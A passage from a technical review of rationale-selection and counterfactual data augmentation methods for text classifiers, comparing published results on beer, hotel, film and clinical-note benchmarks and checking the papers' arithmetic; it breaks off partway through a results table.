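On appearance, the two newest methods are close to the highest possible score, which depends on how much text is selected. Minimum conditional dependence selected 9.5% of the text with a precision of 94.2%, and no model could have scored above 67.9 at that length. When 20% of the text is selected, the maximum is 96.1. At that length, the basic model scored 73.5, minimum conditional dependence 82.3 and maximum remaining discrepancy 84.1.

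### How much depends on the baseline

The two rows for the basic model cover the same method and the same three beer tasks, but their scores differ by as much as 36 points. In 2023, Liu and colleagues copied the lower scores from the paper that introduced Inter-RAT. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported much higher scores from a rerun. Averaged over the three tasks and selections of 10, 20 and 30%, minimum conditional dependence beats the copied scores by 30.8 points and the rerun scores by 7.0.

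At 10%, most of the remaining lead comes from smell, where the basic model's five runs had a standard deviation of 21.7. Four runs near 53 and one near 5 would give roughly the reported mean and standard deviation. If something like this happened, the causal criterion helped on smell mainly by preventing an occasional failed run, which fits the earlier interlocking explanation. On appearance and palate, where the basic model was stable, the leads are 3.9 and 0.7 points.

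The older causal methods do even worse against the rerun of the basic model, which beats INVRAT in all nine beer settings and Inter-RAT in eight. The comparison is not fair, because the INVRAT and Inter-RAT scores still come from the older paper and might also rise with new runs. But Inter-RAT also scored below the basic model on all three hotel tasks at 10%, where its scores do not come from that paper.

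A third set of runs, with about 15% of the text selected, gave similar results. Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the basic model scored 66.5 on appearance and 65.8 on smell, while Inter-RAT scored 51.4 and 59.0. They tuned the basic model by hand but kept Inter-RAT's original settings apart from the selection length, so some of the difference may be due to tuning.

The 2023 paper's main result is that minimum conditional dependence scored up to 13.7 points higher than the shared-encoder model. Liu and colleagues ran that model themselves, so the result does not depend on the copied baseline. But the shared-encoder model was a weaker baseline than it seemed, because at 10% it scored 52.6 on appearance and 42.3 on palate, less than the basic model scored a year later.

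### Pretrained encoders

Zhang and colleagues tested token flipping only with BERT, so the table above omits it. The next table gives F1 scores with BERT on beer reviews, where the model selects about 10% of the words and is penalized for selecting scattered ones. The last row comes from the 2024 paper and the others from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
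| Basic model | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| INVRAT | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
| Token flipping without the causal term | 32.9 | 37.7 | 35.2 |
| Token flipping | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| Maximum remaining discrepancy | 54.6 | 55.1 | – |

Token flipping clearly performs best among the first four rows. The comparison with the last row is less reliable because Zhang and colleagues used a cleaned subset of short reviews, whereas Liu and colleagues state that they use the original data.

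The two groups also seem to compute F1 differently. Token flipping had a precision of 68.0 and a recall of 42.0 on smell, which gives an F1 of 51.9, but the reported score is 49.1. Zhang and colleagues probably averaged the F1 scores of individual reviews, which tends to give a lower figure. The score for maximum remaining discrepancy matches the standard formula. If that formula is used for both methods, the lead of maximum remaining discrepancy on smell shrinks from 6.0 points to 3.2, which is less than the standard deviation of its runs (4.5).

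Most of these scores are lower than those of the basic model with a GRU, although BERT is the stronger network. On cleaned appearance reviews, the shared-encoder model's F1 also fell, from 82.8 with a GRU to 29.8 with BERT. Minimum conditional dependence is an exception, scoring 85.2 on appearance, 82.3 on smell and 61.6 on palate with ELECTRA, another pretrained model. The shared-encoder model scored 18.0, 56.7 and 11.3 with ELECTRA. These runs used cleaned reviews and selections about as long as the human marks, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table.

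Nobody has fully explained the trouble with pretrained encoders, but the learning rate plays a part. In tests on ordinary reviews without the penalty for scattered words, Zhang and colleagues lowered the rate for the shared-encoder model, and F1 rose from 28.0 to 35.4 on smell and from 22.4 to 31.8 on palate. Token flipping scored 26.5 on palate in the same test. They had originally chosen the higher rate because the lower one reduced accuracy, for example from 86.0% to 81.7% on smell. Tuning for accuracy, which doesn't require human-marked rationales, can therefore produce worse rationales.

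Liu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that researchers should test their claims on small models until someone solves the problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) instead divides a pretrained model's layers between selector and predictor. It reports higher F1 on all three beer aspects, but giving either part too many layers lowers the score.

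### What agreement with human marks measures

Liu and colleagues use overlap with the human marks to measure causality, reasoning that annotators assign the label by looking at the causal features. This is doubtful for the beer reviews, because the people who marked the sentences did not give the scores, and they marked what each sentence was about, not whether it influenced the score. A remark that the beer smells "earthy" counts as relevant to smell even if the reviewer didn't care about earthiness.

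Many reviewers also put a letter before each aspect, such as "s" for smell. In those reviews, a program that copied whatever follows the "s" would do well on the benchmark without using the label. The human annotations are good for catching a selector that picks taste comments for the smell label, since the two subjects are easy to tell apart. They don't show which words within a smell comment matter, or whether the reviewer's score had causes outside the text.

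The annotated reviews are also overwhelmingly positive: 923 positive and 13 negative for appearance, 848 and 29 for smell, and 785 and 20 for palate. If a selector began picking only a hyphen in every negative review but still picked the smell comment in every positive one, its F1 would hardly fall. The hotel annotations avoid this problem because they cover about 100 positive and 100 negative reviews for each aspect.

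The score also depends partly on the shape of the selection. Annotators marked continuous passages, so a model that selects continuous passages has an advantage whether or not it has found a cause. Adding the penalty for scattered words raised the F1 of token flipping by 10 to 12 points on each beer aspect. With that penalty in place, the causal term added 2.9 to 11.4 points.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, object to F1 for a different reason. It measures a rationale's *plausibility* (how reasonable it looks to people), not its *faithfulness* (how well it reflects the way the model reached its prediction). Even a predictor that receives only the rationale may use those words in a way no reader would guess.

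### Agreement and robustness

If agreement with human marks meant that a model had found the causes of the label, models with higher agreement should also keep their accuracy when irrelevant text changes. Chen and colleagues tested rationale models by inserting a misleading sentence into each test input. For example, they might add "The tea looks horrible" to a positive review of a beer, although the tea has no bearing on the beer's rating. They compared an ordinary BERT classifier with two rationale models that also use BERT. One is the information-bottleneck model, to which Zhang and colleagues later added their causal term. The other, SPECTRA, selects words by solving an optimisation problem instead of sampling.

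| Model | Beer, original | Beer, with sentence | Hotel, original | Hotel, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 93.8% | 59.5% | 99.5% | 79.3% |
| Information bottleneck | 93.8% | 88.0% | 94.0% | 59.3% |
| SPECTRA | 95.4% | 89.7% | 94.5% | 51.3% |

Selecting words protected the predictor from inserted sentences on beer reviews but made it more vulnerable to them on hotel reviews. The hotel task was to predict cleanliness. When the inserted sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", the information-bottleneck model selected that adjective 98.5% of the time. When the adjective was "old" or "new", the model selected it half the time. The selector had apparently learned to pick words that express cleanliness, regardless of whether they described the hotel.

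F1, which measures agreement with human marks, did not predict this failure. The information-bottleneck model's F1 was 20.5 on beer and 23.5 on hotels, slightly higher on the task where the model failed. On hotels, the inserted sentence lowered F1 only from 23.5 to 22.6, but it lowered accuracy by almost 35 points. Wrongly selecting one adjective barely changes the overlap with the marked passage, but it can reverse the prediction.

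Chen and colleagues also trained selectors directly on human marks for fact-checking and two question-answering tasks. On fact-checking, this raised agreement with the marks from 36.9 to 50.6. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points under attack, compared with 5.2 for the model trained without the marks, but the supervised model had started from a higher accuracy. On all three tasks, the two models' accuracies under attack were within 1.2 points of each other, so training on the marks improved performance on ordinary inputs but gave no extra protection on altered ones.

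Causal methods aim at shifts in which a correlation from the training data disappears, and an inserted sentence is not quite that kind of shift. The punctuation test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer, but its evidence is mixed. On smell, token flipping had the highest F1 and accuracy on the unaltered test reviews. On palate, it again had the highest F1, but only one of the other five methods was less accurate. Retuning the shared-encoder model raised its F1 on smell but greatly reduced its accuracy.

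*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) searches for words that, when inserted into a text, change the selected rationale but not the prediction. Existing models were vulnerable to this attack, generally more so with BERT, so a stable prediction is weak evidence of a stable explanation. Training on human-annotated rationales did not prevent the problem, and adversarial training made predictions more robust but did not significantly improve the rationales.

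In several papers, Liu and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for the claim that a predictor trained on rationales can be more robust, and they suggest using rationales to clean fine-tuning data for large language models. The beer results support this, but the hotel results show that a poor selector can concentrate misleading text instead of removing it.

### Comparison with a large language model

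In 2025, Liu and colleagues compared their norm-based selector with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose language model, and found that the selector did about as well, and sometimes better. They reported a similar result for the method that trains against an attacker. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so neither comparison shows how the best current models would do.

Scoring against the human marks may also favour a language model. If the prompt names the aspect, such as smell, the language model needs only reading comprehension to find the relevant sentences, whereas a rationale model has to learn from the labels alone that smell is the subject. High agreement with the marks would then show that the language model can recognise a topic, but not that it used those sentences for its prediction, because it was given the whole review.

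## Counterfactual data augmentation compared with independence penalties

The methods so far change the model or its training objective. *Counterfactual data augmentation* instead changes the training data by adding copies of the examples with one feature edited. If the nuisance attribute then occurs equally often with every label, it no longer helps the model predict the label.

### Two kinds of edit

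An editor can change the nuisance attribute and keep the label, for instance by turning a favourable review of a comedy into an equally favourable review of a horror film. Or the editor can change the label and keep the rest, for instance by making the comedy review unfavourable. The table shows what each kind of edit does to 1,000 imaginary film reviews, with one edited copy per review.

| Label and genre | Originals | Originals plus copies with the other genre | Originals plus copies with the other label |
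|---|---|---|---|
| positive, comedy | 450 | 600 | 600 |
| positive, horror | 150 | 600 | 400 |
| negative, comedy | 150 | 400 | 600 |
| negative, horror | 250 | 400 | 400 |

In the original data, 75% of comedy reviews are positive, compared with 37.5% of horror reviews. The share of positive reviews is 60% in both genres after the genre edits and 50% in both after the label edits.

The genre edits remove only the correlation between genre and label. If positive reviews also tend to be longer, their copies will be longer too. Label edits remove more correlations, because a copy with the opposite label keeps the original's genre, length and every other unedited feature. These features then occur equally often with both labels, even if nobody has identified them as a problem.

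*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) uses two kinds of edit on photographs. One removes the object and keeps the background, which changes the label. The other alters the background and keeps the object, which leaves the label unchanged.

### Word swaps and human editors

Counterfactual data augmentation got its name from *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018). One of the tasks it studied was coreference resolution, which means finding the words in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Existing models linked "doctor" to "he" in "The doctor ran because he is late" more strongly than they linked it to "she" in the matching sentence. Lu and colleagues' program copies each training document, swaps gendered words from a fixed list, and keeps the original annotations. It leaves a word alone if it refers to a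 named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth". It also uses part-of-speech tags to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".

In one model, the average gap between the male and female versions of test sentences fell from 3.00 to 1.03, and F1 on the ordinary test set rose from 67.2 to 67.4. The test sentences differed only in a swapped pronoun, the same change that the training had covered. Tokpo and Calders (2023) point out in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* that dictionary swaps can produce ungrammatical text and do not generalise beyond the words on the list.

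Because no word list can reverse the sentiment of a whole review, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to do it in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Each worker had to reverse the sentiment of a film review, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or star ratings, and others put praise in quotation marks to make it sarcastic. Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned $0.65 for it. There was rarely a single obvious edit. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average.

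### Evidence for gains on new kinds of text

Kaushik and colleagues trained a recurrent network on about 1,700 original reviews. It classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones. Adding the edited copies to its training data raised these figures to 81.5% and 92.0%. The same addition also stopped linear classifiers from treating "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism.

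A model could score well on edited reviews by learning how crowd workers edit. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the edits have detectable patterns. Accuracy on other kinds of text is better evidence that a model ignores spurious correlations. The table compares models trained on 3,400 original film reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edited copies.

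| Model | Training data | Amazon reviews | Twitter | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | originals | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| Linear (SVM) | with edited copies | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| Recurrent network | originals | 65.9% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Recurrent network | with edited copies | 82.7% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
| BERT | originals | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT | with edited copies | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

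The edited copies helped in 14 of 15 comparisons when two further models are included, but they lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 90.2% to 88.5%.

### Evidence against

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI, but they tested the resulting models only on SNLI and edited pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) tests such models on MNLI, whose sentences come from a wider range of sources. It compares versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on three datasets: 1,700 original pairs, the same pairs plus their edited versions (8,300 in all), and 8,300 unedited pairs.

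Adding the edited versions to the 1,700 originals improved the model, but it did no better than with 8,300 unedited pairs. One likely reason is that the edited set was less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing a pair takes a worker about as long as writing a new one. If so, paying for edits has no obvious advantage over paying for new pairs.

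The model trained with edits did worse than either of the others on one test, which adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. This introduces a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose a film review praises both the acting and the plot, and an editor reverses only the comment on the acting. The praise for the plot now appears once with a positive label and once with a negative one, just like the genre in the table above, so the model learns to ignore the plot as well as the genre.

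They show with a linear model that such incomplete edits can be worse than none. In the model, spurious features predict the training labels as strongly as causal ones do. Let a be the edited features' share of the causal features' total strength (measured by squared means). The error is the mean squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model, which uses every causal feature and no spurious one, on data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Their assumptions lead to these errors:

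no edits: 1/6

incomplete edits: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

Incomplete edits therefore do harm when a is below one half. (Joshi and He give a threshold of 0.767, but their stated assumptions lead to 0.5.)

Their experiments with SNLI show the same problem. They sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. A model trained on inserted words scored 79.3% on test pairs of that type, while a model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs scored 74.9%. On pairs edited by adding or removing a negation, the first model scored 55.0% and the second scored 69.3%. Accuracy on MNLI rose when the training set included more types of edit but stayed the same size.

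The benefit also depended on the model and the amount of data. Edited data helped on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. When training sets were the same size, using edited data raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Apparently, a better pretrained model can learn more of the causal features from ordinary examples, so edits that make some of those features look irrelevant hurt its accuracy more.

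Joshi and He also found that negation caused trouble because the edits increased the share of contradictions among SNLI pairs with a negation, where contradictions were already the majority. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The conditional penalty had helped against this correlation on MNLI. An analyst can aim a penalty at a correlation they have named, but editors who do not have that correlation in mind may strengthen it.

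Later work tried to make the edits more varied. *CORE* (2022) retrieves naturally occurring text and uses it to guide the edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal, because small edits often fail to make models more robust. *CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into subject–relation–object triples, changes some of them, and has a language model write a new text from the modified triples. It aims to counter several biases at once.

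### Edits by language models

Language models can do most of the editing, but their edits are not always right. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) asked three open models to edit texts so that a BERT classifier would change its prediction. With earlier prompting methods, the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, succeeded on 89 to 92% of film reviews but only 31 to 40% of SNLI pairs when it edited the first sentence. Giving the model feedback after each failed attempt raised the best results to 100% on the reviews and 59% on the SNLI pairs.

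Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, tested a single round of editing in six languages. In English, 43 to 51% of edits to sentence pairs and 87 to 92% of edits to texts classified by topic changed the prediction. The most common error was copying the original text. Training on the edits had mixed effects on accuracy and robustness. Both studies used models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the best current ones, so these success rates probably understate what is now possible.

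Counterfactual data augmentation needs edits that change the true label, so a changed prediction is the wrong measure of whether an edit worked. If a classifier relies on genre, a language model can change the classifier's prediction by rewriting a review of a comedy to describe a horror film, without changing the reviewer's verdict. Adding the edited review to the training data with the opposite label would strengthen the spurious correlation between genre and label.

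Checking the edits before training seems to help. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies models that identify the opinion about one aspect of a product or service. On edited test pairs, a model trained on the original data scored 62.8. Adding edited copies made with word lists raised the score to 64.1, while copies from a prompted language model raised it to 68.7 and copies that had passed validation raised it to 74.6. Accuracy on the ordinary test set changed much less, from 87.2% to 88.4% with the validated copies.

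A language model may also change more than the prompt asks for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns of this for preference data, where an edit meant to improve one quality of an answer may also change its spurious features. Another option is to let a rationale selector choose which passage to edit, as Plyler and Chi do.

### What edits and penalties guarantee

Independence penalties compare groups of predictions, so a model can satisfy them even if changing the nuisance attribute raises some predictions and lowers others. Edited pairs reveal these changes in individual predictions. Both members of a pair have the same label, so a binary classifier that predicts different labels for them must misclassify one.

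Training on such pairs does not always produce an invariant predictor. In the earlier example, the phrase "laughed until I cried" appears in every positive review of a comedy and nowhere else. Even after perfect genre edits, the phrase appears only in positive reviews. If both labels are equally common, the best predictor gives a positive label a probability of 1 when the phrase is present and 1/3 when it is absent. Changing the genre of a positive review would therefore change the prediction.

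*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) cites Wang and Veitch's theorem that augmentation leads to the best invariant predictor when the association between label and nuisance is purely spurious. That condition fails here, because the phrase is informative about the label even when the genre is known. A developer who wants invariance anyway can penalize the difference between the two predictions in each pair.

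Reusing the original label for a counterfactual copy also assumes that changing the nuisance attribute would not have changed the label. This is safe for a reviewer's star rating, which comes before the text. It is less safe for helpful votes, because tone can also affect how detailed a review is, which could change the vote count and make the copy's label wrong.

| | Independence penalty | Edits that keep the label | Edits that change the label |
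|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance attribute | named, and recorded for every training example | named | need not be named |
| Causal knowledge | the graph, to choose the right form of independence | that the nuisance does not affect the label | which features determine the label |
| Edits | none | the text as it would be with another value of the nuisance | changes to all the features that determine the label |
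| Result if everything works | predictions independent of the nuisance, overall or within each label | the best invariant predictor, if the association is purely spurious | unedited features no longer predict the label by themselves |
| Typical failure | effects that cancel out across cases | traces of the old nuisance value remain | the model ignores causal features that nobody edited |

### How much data each approach needs

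Feder and colleagues study clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis. Ideally, the data would include every note in every caregiver's style. They prove that, in the anti-causal setting, the best classifier on such data is minimax if the text reveals all the relevant content apart from style.

*Reweighting* can reach the same classifier without any edits. It multiplies the loss on each example by

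P(y) P(z) / P(y, z),

where y is the label and z the nuisance attribute. In the film table, a favourable horror review gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.15 = 1.6, and a favourable comedy review gets 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.8. With unlimited data, this works as well as perfect edits.

With limited data, a few rare examples carry most of the weight. As a rule of thumb, N weighted examples are worth about N divided by the average squared weight. Suppose both labels and both nuisance values are equally common. If label and nuisance agree 70% of the time, the average squared weight is 1.19, so 1,000 examples are worth about 840. At 95% agreement they are worth about 190, and at 99% about 40. (The formula in the paper has the two distributions the other way round, which would keep this average below 2 however strong the correlation.)

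Feder and colleagues derive an error bound for counterfactual data augmentation. Its sampling term does not grow with the strength of the spurious correlation, but it also has a term for the distance between the generated texts and the true counterfactuals, which more training data does not reduce. In a simulation with eight nuisance values, 600 training examples and a strong correlation, edits that moved the spurious features only about 20% of the way still beat reweighting. Reweighting did better once there was enough additional data.

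### Experiments against reweighting and penalties

If a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records their readings, a language model imitating that caregiver's style may treat the readings as part of the style and invent some for other patients. Feder and colleagues therefore use additional records, such as medications and laboratory results, to find comparable patients.

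For clinical notes, their main method edits vector representations instead of words. To estimate how caregiver B would have written a patient's discharge summary, it looks for a similar patient who had the same caregiver earlier in the stay, but whose summary B wrote. It takes the change from that patient's earlier note to the summary and adds it to the first patient's earlier note. This assumes that B's involvement would have had the same effect on both patients' notes. For restaurant reviews, where the nuisance attribute was whether a review mentioned the food, GPT-4 rewrote each review using others with matching ratings as a guide.

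The table shows F1 for finding private demographic details in notes from a different source than the training notes, and accuracy on restaurant reviews after the spurious correlation shifted. In unguided augmentation, a language model wrote extra examples without matching.

| Method | Clinical notes (F1) | Restaurant reviews (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.9 | 64% |
| Reweighting | 70.0 | 68% |
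| Reweighting and MMD penalty | 69.6 | – |
| Unguided augmentation | 66.5 | 62% |
| Augmentation with matching | 71.9 | 75% |

Matched augmentation performed best on both tasks. Unguided augmentation did slightly worse than no augmentation, so the gain did not come from having more text. On a third task, recognising medical conditions, the MMD penalty, IRM, Group DRO and reweighting all outperformed ordinary training when tested at new hospitals. Augmentation did better still, raising precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8.

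These results favour augmentation, but the comparison was uneven. The matching used medical records that the penalty methods did not use. The clinical models also trained on batches of 32 notes. If the MMD penalty runs used the same batch size, it was probably too small for so many caregivers.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trains classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the disease correlates with the angle of the X-ray. Under the strongest correlation, adding generated images with the other angle reduced the model's reliance on the angle, measured as the rate of changed predictions, from 0.593 to 0.115. Neither duplicating the rare combinations of angle and disease nor standard changes such as cropping and rotation kept this rate close to its unbiased level. The comparison did not include an independence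 penalty, and it used the same kind of generated image for both training and measurement, which gives augmentation an advantage.

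## Augmentation guided by rationales

An edit that reverses the label is useful only if it changes the text that the label depends on. Human editors can find that text, but they are slow and expensive. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2021) uses a rationale selector instead. The selector is trained in the ordinary way, by maximum mutual information (MMI), so it may well pick a comment about taste when the label is about smell. The method therefore works only if edits guided by a faulty selector can help train a better one.

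### One round of editing

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a selector and a predictor on the original reviews.
2. Freeze both, delete the selected words from each review, and fill the gap with text that fits the opposite label.
3. Add these copies to the originals, with their labels reversed.
4. Train a new selector and predictor on the combined data.

The new text comes from two masked language models, which fill in missing words. One generates positive text and the other negative text. Both are trained to produce edited reviews that the frozen rationale model gives the intended label and that another network cannot distinguish from real reviews. In one published example, a remark about a mild, grainy smell became praise for caramel malt and toffee, while the comments on colour and taste stayed the same.

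If the selector always finds the smell comment, each taste comment ends up with one positive and one negative label. Taste then carries no information about the smell label, while smell remains as informative as before. If the selector picks the taste comment by mistake, the copy might combine a good smell with a terrible taste under a negative label. Taste still predicts the label in such pairs, but smell no longer does.

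Plyler and colleagues count a round as successful if the spurious text loses more information about the label than the target text does. With Iₐ for the mutual information in the augmented data, the condition is

[I(taste; Y) − Iₐ(taste; Y)] − [I(smell; Y) − Iₐ(smell; Y)] > 0.

Augmentation has to widen smell's lead over taste in information about the label. If the two comments are equally informative at first, the selector must be right more than half of the time. It can make more errors if taste is the more informative comment, but must make fewer if taste is less informative, because there is then little information to remove from taste. Suppose smell matches the label 90% of the time and taste only 60%. Taste then carries only 0.03 bits of information about the label, and smell loses more than that if the selector errs in more than about 2% of reviews.

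The table gives the precision of the selected words, in percent, for seven tasks. Same-label copies come from the same language models but keep the original label, so they show how much extra text helps by itself. The antonym method replaces selected words with antonyms from a dictionary.

| Task | No copies | Same-label copies | Antonyms | Opposite-label copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel location | 26.1 | 31.4 | 12.3 | 39.8 |
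| Beer appearance | 56.3 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 67.8 |
| Beer smell | 45.4 | 41.7 | 11.7 | 61.8 |
| Beer palate | 35.0 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 41.2 |
| Beer appearance, weaker correlations | 86.9 | 82.0 | 67.7 | 82.8 |
| Beer smell, weaker correlations | 79.7 | 83.6 | 9.3 | 86.7 |
| Beer palate, weaker correlations | 46.4 | 66.0 | 10.8 | 67.8 |

On the beer reviews with their natural correlations, same-label copies lowered precision and opposite-label copies raised it by 6 to 16 points, so the reversal itself matters. The evidence is weaker in the last three rows. For palate, same-label copies account for nearly all of the gain, and the standard deviation without copies was 29 points. Plyler and colleagues attribute such high variance to runs in which the selector learned little or nothing, and adding either kind of copy seems to have prevented such runs. For appearance, augmentation made results worse,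 as the theory predicts when the selector is good and spurious correlations are weak.

### Swapping sentences and repeating the round

If the second selector is better than the first, its edits should be better too. Plyler and colleagues therefore suggested repeating the procedure, and Plyler and Chi did so in 2025. Training new language models for every round would have taken a lot of computation, so they swapped sentences between reviews instead. The selector picks one sentence per review, and the program overwrites it with a sentence that the selector picked from a review with the opposite label.

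The swap is made without regard to the rest of the review, so a copy can contradict itself. This matters little for beer reviews, where one sentence about smell fits about as well as another, but swapping individual words the same way would mostly produce nonsense.

For each label, the program adds to the pool only selected sentences from reviews that the predictor classified correctly, and of these only the 10% with the most confident predictions. It draws new swaps in every epoch. It also leaves out originals with large prediction errors and keeps the augmented dataset the same size as the original one. Plyler and Chi adopted these limits after a small experiment on palate, in which the model failed to learn from augmented data that included every original.

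Each later round trains three selectors from scratch and a fourth that starts from the previous round's selector. The program chooses the one with the lowest loss on held-out data, provided that the set of selected sentences is changing less than in the round before. It stops when it chooses the fourth selector and further training has not improved that selector. All experiments stopped within five rounds.

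Many selectors degenerated by learning to pick the first sentence for one label and a later sentence for the other, so the sentence's position revealed the label. Plyler and Chi discarded any saved version of a model in which the positions of the selected sentences differed too much between the two labels. Augmentation could not reliably solve this problem because it removes correlations already in the data, and Liu and colleagues showed that a selector can create new ones from clean data.

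### How errors carry over into the new data

Plyler and Chi remark that, by the earlier error analysis, the first selectors of 2021 were too poor for augmentation to help, yet it did. They explain that the analysis considered only the worst case, in which every wrong selection also leads to a wrong replacement.

They describe a round with two rates. The *error rate* α is the share of reviews in which the selector picks the spurious text (taste) instead of the target text (smell). The rate β is the share of edits in which the inserted text concerns the right aspect, whatever text it replaces. The table applies the four combinations to a positive review that says the beer smells great and tastes fantastic. "Half" means a comment stays informative in the originals but not in the copies.

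| Text replaced | Text inserted | Copy, labelled negative | Smell stays informative | Taste stays informative | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smell | smell | smells terrible, tastes fantastic | fully | no | (1 − α)β |
| smell | taste | tastes terrible, tastes fantastic | half | half | (1 − α)(1 − β) |
| taste | smell | smells great, smells terrible | half | half | αβ |
| taste | taste | smells great, tastes terrible | no | fully | α(1 − β) |

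Adding up the rows, smell keeps its original relation with the label in a share

k = (1 − α + β) / 2

of the augmented data, and taste keeps its own in the remaining 1 − k. Everywhere else, a comment matches the label only half of the time.

The inserted sentences come from the same selector, so Plyler and Chi assume that β = 1 − α, which gives k = 1 − α. In their example, smell matches the label 90% of the time, taste matches it 85% of the time, and α is 0.27. After one round,

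P(label | smell) = 0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.50 ≈ 0.79

P(label | taste) = 0.27 × 0.85 + 0.73 × 0.50 ≈ 0.59.

The information from smell falls by about half, from 0.53 bits to 0.26, but the information from taste falls further, from 0.39 to 0.03. Smell's lead therefore grows from about 0.14 bits to 0.24. At these probabilities, a round meets the success condition if α is below about 0.37.

With β = 1 − α, however, these formulas are the same as those for the 2021 worst case, in which smell also keeps its relation with the label in a share 1 − α of the data. Mistaken insertions therefore raise the tolerance for errors only if β is larger than 1 − α. Restricting the pool to correct predictions hardly helps, raising β in the example from 0.73 to 0.74, because taste predicts the label almost as well as smell does. The confidence filter would have to raise β further. If it raised β to 0.90, smell's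 lead after one round would be 0.32 bits instead of 0.24, but a model can also be very confident about a strongly worded taste comment.

Another likely reason poor selectors succeed is that reviews discuss more than two aspects. In the worst-case analysis, each kind of comment keeps its relation with the label in proportion to how often the selector picks it. If a selector picks smell 40% of the time and each of four other aspects 15% of the time, its error rate is 60%. But smell would match the label 66% of the time in the new data, and each of the others at most about 55%, so smell would still stand out, though its lead in bits would be smaller.

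### Convergence on the right text or the wrong one

A round turns one error rate into another. The current α determines how much information each comment keeps, which determines how often the next selector errs:

αₖ₊₁ = ψ(αₖ).

To work out ψ, Plyler and Chi replace the neural selector with a simple rule that picks whichever comment agrees with the label more often in n examples. With 35 examples and the original rates of 90% and 85%, this rule picks taste about 27% of the time, the starting point used above.

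The function ψ never decreases, because a selector that picks taste more often leaves taste more informative for the next one. So if one round lowers the error rate, every later round lowers it further or leaves it unchanged. The error rate cannot fall below the value it would have if taste carried no information, and Plyler and Chi prove that it converges to that value, but only if it starts below a threshold α_T. At the threshold, a round leaves the error rate unchanged. Above it, the error rate rises until smell carries no information and the selector has settled on taste.

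In the example, the threshold is about 0.55. The table shows results for three starting points, using a normal approximation and assuming that the errors in the two comments are independent.

| Starting error rate | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.03 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.04 | under 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |

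In the middle row, where the error rate is 0.45, a single round fails the success condition, and its selector is no better than one trained on the original data. The second round does far better because it starts from an error rate of 0.29.

More data helps the rule compare the two comments more reliably. With too few examples, there may be no starting point from which the error falls, and the process then settles near one half if both comments were initially equally informative.

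The stopping rule does not distinguish between the two outcomes, because a selector that has settled on taste picks the same sentences every round, just as one that has settled on smell does. The taste selector's loss on the augmented data may also be low, because the copies have made taste the better predictor there. Computing α requires marked text, but a developer could estimate it by reading a few dozen selected sentences before the first round.

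### Precision on eight datasets

Plyler and Chi tested the method on three beer aspects, three hotel aspects and two sets of reviews written by Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. The table gives the percentage of selected sentences that people had marked as relevant, with the standard deviation over three runs. For the generated reviews, keywords such as "connect" or "flavor" replaced human marks. The complement method, by Yu and colleagues, penalises information left outside the rationale.

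| Task | Complement method | MMI (no copies) | One round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 56.4 ± 11.3 | 47.5 ± 21.3 | 62.9 ± 23.1 | 66.6 ± 17.5 |
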